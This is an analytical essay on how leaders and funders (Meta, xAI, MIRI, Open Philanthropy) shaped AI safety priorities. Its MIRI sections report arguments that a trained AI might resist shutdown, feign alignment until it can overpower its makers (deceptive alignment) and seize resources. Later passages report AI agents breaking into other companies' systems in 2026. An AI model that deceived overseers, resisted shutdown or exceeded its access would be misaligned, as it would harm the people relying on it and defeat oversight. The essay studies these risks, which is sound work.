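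Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The four sets of staff who approved the document had not caught the problem. Two weeks after confirming the document, with a Senate investigation under way, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

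Zuckerberg's role is unusually well documented. Reuters reported that he had scolded managers for being too cautious about chatbots and complained that safety restrictions made them boring. Documents New Mexico filed in a lawsuit indicate that he approved minors' access to AI companions despite safety staff's warnings about sexual conversations. Meta replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively and that he had wanted to block explicit material for younger users. Even on Meta's account, the safety staff had no way to insist on their objection, because nobody at the company could overrule Zuckerberg.

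### Opposite fears and similar marks

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the letter calling for a pause, gave both xAI and Meta a D for safety. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, so hostility to him is probably not the reason for xAI's mark. SaferAI, another rater, scored risk management at 22% for Meta and 18% for xAI, though Google DeepMind's 20% fell between them. The incidents at both companies suggest that the low marks reflect problems in practice as well as gaps in documentation.

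The two leaders' different fears about AI show in which public rules they accepted and in their companies' own safety frameworks. In 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, although it would have covered xAI. Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers and rejected the rest, while Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI's framework also addressed loss of control before Meta's did.

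The same reader would have wrongly expected xAI to test its models more carefully. Musk's fear of catastrophe led him to support rules for everyone and to put a danger on a list, but not to delay Grok 4 until its safety report was ready. It also didn't protect the people in the photographs, who faced a different kind of harm. Musk and Zuckerberg held similar views on matters closer to the product. Both were trying to catch up with stronger labs, thought their chatbots too restrained, and ran social networks where they had recently relaxed the rules on what people could post.

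Leaders' beliefs may therefore still set priorities, but their estimates of the chance of extinction are a poor guide to those priorities. Their views on speed, censorship and whether one company's restraint makes any difference explain more of what happened at xAI and Meta. Competition explains why the two companies hurried, but other labs faced it too and still published safety reports with most of their major models. Musk and Zuckerberg were freer than any of their rivals to accept a delay, because no investor could have removed them for it.

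## MIRI: a research institute built on one thinker's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has influenced it mostly through an argument that his colleagues accept. MIRI is a nonprofit that spends about $7 million a year, and it has no shares that could give him the voting control Musk and Zuckerberg have at their companies. It has changed its strategy several times since 2000 and once reversed its purpose.

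### The plan to build superhuman AI quickly

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024) writes that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

Yudkowsky reconstructed his early reasoning in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he recalls starting from the possibility that life has no meaning. In that case every outcome is worth the same, and it makes no difference what anyone does. If p is the probability that life does have meaning, the expected advantage of building a superintelligence is:

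p × (advantage if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned that if life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility shouldn't affect his decisions. He thought he could therefore act as if life had meaning. Since philosophers had failed to discover what the meaning was, he concluded that somebody should build a mind that could.

The zero is a mistake, because people would rather stay alive whether or not anyone can prove that life has meaning. Yudkowsky also came to think he had confused what people mean by "right" with an argument that would compel any possible mind. A machine could understand everything people believe about morality without caring about any of it.

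### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In a December 1998 email exchange preserved in Yudkowsky (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he was not at all certain that a superintelligent being would be moral, since some very intelligent people are wicked. Yudkowsky had already conceded that machines not bound by morality would be "a REAL problem", but he kept his plan.

By his own account, Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, when he realized that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how he therefore tried to work out a backup morality for an AI and saw from the details that the problem was hard.

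For two years this changed little. Yudkowsky gave up the idea of an open-source crash programme, but he still intended to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he blames the delay on how gradually he changed his mind, which let him admit a 10% chance of having been wrong, then 20%, and each time adjust his reasons for the same plan. Late in 2002 he concluded that his original designs would have killed everyone, if they were coherent enough to do anything, and he abandoned the plan. The institute turned to making AI safe around 2003.

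He wrote these accounts about six years later to teach readers how to reason, and he warns that he doesn't trust his memory. But the 1998 email confirms his original view, and the story isn't flattering, because he took four years to accept an objection that somebody had put to him plainly.

The reversal is also unusually clear evidence that a leader's opinion set a priority. The institute changed its purpose because Yudkowsky changed his mind. AI was hardly more dangerous in 2003 than in 2000, and no investor, rival or regulator seems to have demanded the change.

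### Why AI might pursue goals nobody intended

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that replaced the old plan. They argue that AI will keep improving past human ability, and that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, which would be lethal. They add that governments can still prevent this by acting forcefully enough.

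The claim about wrong goals depends on how developers train AI. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a modern system so that it scores better on its training tasks, but they do not write goals into it. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for years, compares this to evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. Training could likewise produce a machine with a goal that merely coincided with high scores during training.

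Such a machine could harm people without hating them. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) explains that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, including those that people are using. By the same reasoning, the machine would have a motive to avoid being switched off.

Nobody could repair an AI that had already overpowered its makers, so safety methods would have to work the first time a system became strong enough to do that. The argument is alarming and also hard to test, because tests on weaker systems might not help much. A system that can't yet overpower its makers has a reason to behave well until it can.

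Someone can accept parts of the argument but reject its conclusion if they think that training usually gets an AI's goals roughly right, or that AI will improve gradually enough for people to notice and fix problems. The economist Robin Hanson argued that progress would be gradual and widely shared in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published as a book.

### Mathematics about ideal agents

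If testing can't establish that an AI is safe, theory has to. In October 2013 Yudkowsky explained the mission to Holden Karnofsky, who had published a critique of the institute the year before. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilization was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it" by finding people who could map the theoretical problems and money to pay them.

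The researchers studied idealized agents, imaginary reasoners simple enough to prove theorems about. One problem was how an AI could trust an improved successor. Suppose the AI wants a proof that whatever the successor concludes is true, and both use the same formal system of mathematics. The AI would then have to assume that everything the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, from 1955, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. So no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true. The AI could fully trust only successors that reason in a weaker system, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

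Another problem was uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't assign a 10% chance to some uncomputed digit of pi being a 7. In 2016 MIRI researchers published a solution called logical induction. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets the prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

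Soares called the aim of this work "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The work doesn't show how to build a safe AI, and MIRI didn't say it did. MIRI avoided mainstream machine learning because it expected systems built that way to be too opaque to make safe, even after much work on their reliability.

A commenter, apparently Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to this approach under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The commenter argued that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would finish only after someone else had built the first powerful AI. Both predictions look good now. The most capable systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and MIRI's theorems are of little use for understanding them. But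 Yudkowsky had already argued in the post that even the best project available can kill everyone, so he would not have accepted speed as a reason to proceed.

### Private research, and the failure of the main programme

In 2017 MIRI started a second programme, based on ideas from Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Its researchers would write software to test new foundations for AI, which they hoped could replace gradient descent and be transparent from the start. In November 2018 the institute announced that it would keep most of its results private by default.

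Soares defended the policy by arguing that a deep insight into safe AI might also help somebody build dangerous AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would. He added that researchers reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. He also expected drawbacks, including less scientific feedback and more difficulty recruiting staff and persuading donors, and thought MIRI would feel most of them in full. The policy was feasible partly because MIRI was less short of money than before. Soares was optimistic about the research, and wrote that nobody involved expected it "to die soon".

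Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether it had failed because they had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong.

This was an unusually frank admission. But by Soares's definition, the programme failed when two of the people who devised it lost confidence in it. Outsiders had not seen the work, so they couldn't judge whether the two had given up too early or too late, or which of the three explanations was right. MIRI also faced little financial pressure to show the public results, since Open Philanthropy had provided $4.38 million of its roughly $6.4 million in support that year.

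The same update reported that MIRI's leaders were as pessimistic as ever about most other researchers' approaches. That conclusion seems hasty. If the theory behind their own programme might have been wrong, their judgments about other programmes might have been wrong too, because they were based on similar theory. The leaders could fairly answer that their failure was further evidence that the problem is hard. But it was also a reason to doubt their opinion of the alternatives.

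### The debates with Ngo and Christiano

MIRI then spent more time arguing with other safety researchers. In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky held a series of long online discussions with Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, which MIRI published. Ngo asked whether an AI could be excellent at answering scientific questions without pursuing large goals of its own. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely to help, because he believed the danger comes from searching for plans that achieve difficult things. In his view, a machine good enough to find such plans is already dangerous, even if people carry them out.

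Ngo replied that Yudkowsky was treating a loose abstraction as a law of nature, and asked what it had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky compared his confidence to that of a physicist who knows, without inspecting every wheel, that a perpetual motion machine won't work. Ngo had the stronger argument. Physicists can dismiss such machines because thermodynamics has made a great many correct predictions, and Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence has nothing like that record.

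Paul Christiano, who had led safety research on language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would improve. They managed to find a question to bet on, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he had thought the result twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should shift the odds between their views by only two to one.

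On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem, so people should try to die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival:

dignity = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that humanity survives, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Moving from odds of 1 to 1,000 to odds of 2 to 1,000 counts as much as moving from a 33% chance of survival to 50%, although the second change saves about 167 times as many lives in expectation. The measure gives people a reason to keep working when every available improvement is tiny, and Yudkowsky also hoped it would discourage desperate and unethical schemes. Readers could take the post as a joke because of its date, but he broadly meant it.

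That June Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect extinction, and Christiano answered with a list of agreements and disagreements. Christiano agreed that AI might deliberately and permanently take power from people, that this could happen with little warning, and that much safety research avoided the hardest problems. But he accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments before it. Christiano expected researchers to produce deception in weaker systems and study it. He also thought AI could speed up safety research before it became dangerous, because checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it.

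Yudkowsky doubted that people could reliably tell a good safety proposal from a persuasive bad one. Soares argued in two essays that summer that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour did not, and that most research plans, including Christiano's, failed to address this problem. Christiano seems right that experiments are informative, and labs have since learned a good deal from models they trained to deceive. The two sides still disagree about whether those lessons will hold for much stronger systems.

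### From research to public alarm

MIRI's next change of strategy came more from events than from a founder's thinking. According to Bourgon, GPT-4 and the model behind the first ChatGPT impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article in Time calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most-read page for a week.

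Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, replaced Soares as chief executive that autumn, and Soares became president. In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Five years earlier Soares had insisted that MIRI did not do outreach. Bourgon thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but all other plans seemed to him even less likely to succeed. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) set the objective of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

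The new management kept MIRI's view of the danger. Bourgon shared Yudkowsky's premise, and after ChatGPT he had more hope in governments and less in researchers. Lisa Thiergart, a recently hired research manager, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI's greater strength lay in research, and that evidence aimed at government scientists and lab leaders would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. MIRI published her dissent and went ahead with the new priorities. One reader objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many with similar assumptions, so their failures were weak evidence that nobody could solve it.

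In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found it more accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conceded on his blog that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had.

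By then MIRI still did only a little in-house research on making AI safe, it reported in a request to donors for $6 million (MIRI, 2025). The fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's communications team had about seven members, including both authors. A separate governance team worked out how a halt might function. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but leave people free to use today's safe applications.

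After AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, many more people were ready to listen. In October, Soares told Fortune he thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). People outside MIRI now share such fears. The same month, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in Time that he saw about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone.

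### Whether MIRI could find out that it is wrong

Critics say that no result could change MIRI's mind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a version of this charge against the book. They have an interest in the answer, because they run Mechanize, a company trying to automate work, and they admit that their critics think it will help destroy the world. Still, the difficulty they raise is real, since MIRI can count misbehavior by today's models as support and explain good behavior by saying that the models are too weak to rebel or clever enough to wait.

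MIRI's defenders can answer that a claim about a single future event may be true even if nobody can test it beforehand. Those who expect current methods to work on superintelligence can't test that beforehand either. Both sides therefore have good reason to be uncertain, but this gives little support to a book that says everyone will die.

Matthew Barnett pointed out in 2023 that language models understand human values fairly well, although MIRI had long presented the difficulty of specifying those values as a central problem. MIRI's researchers replied that they had always worried about whether a machine would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. That distinction is sound, and the young Yudkowsky missed it in 1998. But the 2014 agenda also listed defining "beneficial behavior" as a difficulty, and that now looks easier, so MIRI should be at least a little less pessimistic.

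MIRI has given up plans before, including its founding goal and its main research programme. Bourgon writes that if a typical MIRI belief turns out to be wrong, the institute should abandon it. But since 2003 MIRI has kept the premise that making superintelligence safe is extraordinarily hard, and the failure of its research left it more convinced. Yudkowsky once abandoned a premise, but he was 23 and had little to lose. If he abandoned this one today, he would have to tell his staff, his donors and the readers of his bestseller that he had frightened them needlessly.

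None of this makes the premise false, and parts of it have spread to the labs. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and several co-authors, with MIRI's support, described how a trained AI might pretend to share its developers' goals until it was safe to stop. They called this "deceptive alignment", and Google DeepMind later added this risk to its safety framework. The labs might have reached the idea without MIRI, since Legg and others already feared losing control of AI. But Hubinger's paper was public and about ordinary machine learning, so researchers outside MIRI could criticize it and build on it, which they couldn't do with the private programme that MIRI's leaders had considered more promising.

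## Open Philanthropy: one donor couple, and an adviser who changed his mind

Open Philanthropy provided about two-thirds of MIRI's support in 2020. Eight years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, had argued that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating. He advised the same couple throughout, but his opinion changed. Of all the cases, this is the closest to a clean test of how far one person's judgment can set safety priorities.

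### Whose money, and whose judgment

The money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna explains in an account published by Stanford PACS, Stanford University's center on philanthropy, that they chose not to hire staff for their foundation, Good Ventures. They worked instead with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started in 2007. The joint project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly, it said, to attract other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

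The couple kept formal control and could refuse any recommendation. Karnofsky's authority was informal but extensive, and he acknowledged it more plainly than heads of AI labs usually acknowledge theirs. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that the organization's process ensured that "key individuals (including myself) carry major weight" in choosing causes and grants. He compared the organization to a hedge fund, whose investments change when its managers see the world differently.

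The organization's share of AI safety funding depends on what one counts. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of the main funders, supplies these rough figures in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
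| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

On these numbers, Coefficient gave 72% of the total in 2025, or 67% excluding a fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general. Its share for 2026 is probably no more than 54%, because its billion dollars must also cover pandemics and other catastrophes. Some money appears in two rows, and the list leaves out governments and the labs' own safety teams. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, in what had been "a one-donor field".

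### The critique of 2012

In June 2010, Karnofsky already thought that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject (GiveWell, 2010). But he didn't think donating to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good use of money.

He gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence, had a proof that its goals were friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the proof. Even then, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

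Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent makes the same kind of calculation and then acts on it. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so he expected general AI to do so too. He thought such an AI would have no motive to trick its users and could help them work out how to build safe agents. He argued that by assuming AI would be an agent, the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

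This argument held up for a while, since the first popular chatbots only answered users' questions. Then companies turned the same models into agents, because an agent can do more of a customer's work. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and replied that anyone so reckless wouldn't bother with a theory of friendliness either. That is a fair point against the institute's plan, but it gives no reason to expect AI to remain a tool. He also assumed that users could see how a tool had reached its answer, which is hard with neural networks.

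### What changed his mind

Karnofsky says the most important change was in how he interpreted experts' silence. In 2012 he assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that if they didn't endorse the institute's arguments, they probably had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. But silence is evidence against a claim only if experts are more likely to keep quiet when the claim is false than when it is true. If experts have never thought about the claim, they will keep quiet in both cases.

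Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the danger, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular reason to dismiss it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more carefully. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it got a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the researchers he came across used his argument about tools.

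A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and now thought agents might be easier to build than tools. He summarized this in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, published on 6 September 2016.

His account is creditable, because he had made a prediction that could fail and said so when it did. His substitute for the missing experts is less reassuring. He concluded that nobody qualified as an expert on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. From then on he would give more weight to arguments that were popular among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. But someone who finds a danger silly is unlikely to spend ten years on it,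 so the people who have thought about it longest will mostly believe in it.

Karnofsky had once guarded against this. He enjoyed the community's way of arguing and had suspected that this was a weakness. By 2016 he trusted that way of arguing much more. He was also sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford before joining Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a real but minor influence. He may be right, although people aren't good at judging such influences on themselves.

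### How clean the test is

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year, mainly in how senior staff spent their time. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He ranked misuse and accidents above lost jobs and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually, attract more attention from others and be less likely to cause a global catastrophe. He described his views as fairly representative of those of his colleagues working on AI.

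The donors were the same people in 2016 as in 2012, but they were giving far more. In a June 2017 talk transcribed by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky said 2016 was the first year of giving at a high level, with over $100 million in grants. If the institute had persuaded him in 2012, he would have had much less to spend on its cause. Machine learning had also improved since then, Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and most of Karnofsky's reasons for changing his mind were about how other people had reacted, so a different adviser might have changed their mind too.

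But other foundations saw the same events, and hardly any acted on them. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no other private funder working on the problem at Musk's scale, and Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI. So Karnofsky's judgment probably best explains why this fortune went into AI safety so early.

This doesn't explain as well why the money kept coming after Karnofsky left in April 2024. That year the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. The chief executive by then was Alexander Berger, who had joined to research global health and was at first a little sceptical of the focus on AI, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Perhaps Karnofsky had hired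 people who would continue his work, or perhaps anybody would have made AI safety a priority after seeing the models of 2025.

### The grants, and a seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy began in 2015 by helping to fund a round of research grants at the Future of Life Institute. In August 2016 it gave about $5.6 million for a new center under Russell at Berkeley, a grant that *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* connected to Karnofsky's change of view. That year it also gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a further $3.75 million over three years.

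These sums are small compared with the March 2017 grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. By one estimate, total spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million, which can't have included this grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't need the money and was really getting a stamp of approval as a safety project. But on OpenAI's later figures, the grant made up roughly a fifth of all the donations it ever received, which casts doubt on his claim that it didn't need the money.

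Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected more from the partnership than from the money. OpenAI had asked for help with safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal, under which Karnofsky would join the board, oversee safety and governance with one other director, and visit about once a week. It reasoned that if powerful AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would matter far more than groups that only studied the risks.

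The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, the grant's recipient, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that they lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who recommended the grant and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties was honest, but it couldn't make his judgment independent.

When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four remaining directors, so he was on the board when it published its Charter and created its for-profit arm. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that he got the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but granted that it is hard to establish what would have happened without him. In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky said the seat let Open Philanthropy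 help with governance early on, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has harmed the world.

He left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had started Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Open Philanthropy had also given $55 million to start her research center at Georgetown, which opened in 2019. In 2023 she voted to dismiss Altman. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy had any part in that vote, but people it had employed or funded still had a say at OpenAI after it no longer had its own board seat.

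### How a funder's view spreads without orders

Applicants read a funder's stated priorities before deciding what to propose. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organizations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and published a list of projects it would like to see. According to Manifund, Coefficient automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. An economist who wants to study how AI affects wages will either not apply or try to present the work as research on catastrophic risk, so nobody has to turn the economist down. The priorities Karnofsky set out in 2016 therefore still affect what people propose, though he left more than two years ago.

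The grants also shape careers. Kairos, which supports university groups on AI safety, announced $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. In September 2026 it took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers, and by 1 November it had made 1,276 grants. A student can join a group, take a course, get a grant to switch fields and find a first job at a place like Redwood Research, with the same donors paying for at least part of every step. By then, most of the student's friends and referees will be people who think catastrophe is the danger that matters most, even if nobody has told the student what to believe.

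Sociologists have described the process similarly. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), examines web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argues that these build the community and its body of knowledge at the same time. Agreement among a thousand people in the field is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who formed their opinions independently. This doesn't count against the community's beliefs, since most young fields grow with the help of patrons and courses, including fields that turn out to be right.

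### Whether the money silences critics

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, which argued that one techno-utopian outlook dominated the study of existential risk and that its adherents were unrepresentative of humanity. In a post about the paper, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that they didn't know whether the fear of losing funding was justified.

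Some readers replied that reviewers may simply have thought the paper was weak. Others pointed out that effective altruists encourage criticism and ran a contest in 2022 with $100,000 in prizes for it. Open Philanthropy has paid people who turned out to disagree with it. It was the main funder of Epoch AI, a research group where Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu worked before they founded Mechanize and attacked MIRI's book.

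Cremer and Kemp named nobody and reported no threat from any funder, so their account is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy punished critics, though it is better evidence that people expected it to. Researchers who keep quiet never find out how the funder would have reacted, so the fear can persist even if it is groundless. A prize doesn't help much, because it pays once, while a research grant pays a salary. Funders do sometimes respond to what people say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate grantmaker, withdrew a recommended grant because of a researcher's public statements, which it called objectionable and disturbing. It may have had good reason, but other applicants will have noticed that public statements can lose them a grant.

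### The dispute over tests and conditional promises

Critics have also asked whether the field put too much into a single plan. When Karnofsky defended the new version of Anthropic's RSP on LessWrong in 2026, one commenter argued that since about 2023 most of the field's resources had gone into testing models for dangerous abilities and persuading companies and governments to promise precautions if the tests found any. METR and Apollo Research were supposed to supply the tests. The commenter thought around 60% of talent and funding had gone into plans like this.

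Others called this an overstatement. They pointed to work on reducing the risk that models pursue goals of their own, such as Redwood's, and said that METR and Apollo had both moved away from the plan at least a year earlier. Someone from METR said that only two or three of its staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join it. Another commenter recognized about half the staff as people who had been involved in AI safety for years. The two discussed more than a dozen of them by name but didn't agree on who counted.

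Nobody added up the grants, so the 60% is an informed guess. Even half that would be a lot to commit to a plan that depended on governments turning the promises into law. One defender of the conditional policies conceded that the critics' view had held up better. Karnofsky agreed that political support had fallen well short of his hopes, but he thought this counted even more against those who had wanted an immediate pause.

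Staff from the testing groups also investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A Redwood scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient provided the grant mentioned in the title.

### Attempts to spread the risk of being wrong

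In December 2016, Karnofsky described a way to avoid the danger of relying on one outlook, called worldview diversification. Open Philanthropy would give substantial money to each moral outlook it found plausible, whether that meant helping poor people now, reducing animal suffering or protecting future generations. It has kept to this policy, and about half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expected to give in 2026 was for GiveWell's recommended health charities, in what it called a one-off increase. The policy protects funding for malaria prevention if an adviser becomes enthusiastic about AI, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the AI budget is going to the wrong dangers.

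In 2023, Open Philanthropy addressed that problem more directly with a contest, offering $225,000 for essays that might change its views on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Most winners argued that AGI was further off or less dangerous than many people in the field thought. There is little public sign that the essays changed any grants, and within two years spending on AI safety had roughly doubled. AI had also improved enormously by then, so the judges may have taken the essays seriously and then seen stronger evidence on the other side.

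In 2024 the donors stopped funding several subjects through Good Ventures, including the welfare of wild animals and the possible sentience of AI systems. Moskovitz explained that such grants used up attention and reputation as well as money. The advisers could look for other donors but couldn't overrule him. Open Philanthropy later wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it was recruiting donors partly because they could support areas and groups that Good Ventures was not well placed to fund.

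The field briefly had a second large donor. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year. The fund brought new money but not new judgment about how to spend it. Nick Beckstead, who ran it, had shared a house with Karnofsky and had investigated the 2017 grant to MIRI for Open Philanthropy. In November 2022 the fund's staff resigned and FTX went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Many grantees never got money they had been promised. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply but paused most of its own new commitments of this kind, so the collapse left the field more dependent on one couple than before.

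### Whether new donors bring new judges

The donor base has widened since then. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses contributions from the big AI companies and their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, more than twice as much as the year before. That was only about a fifth of its giving across all causes.

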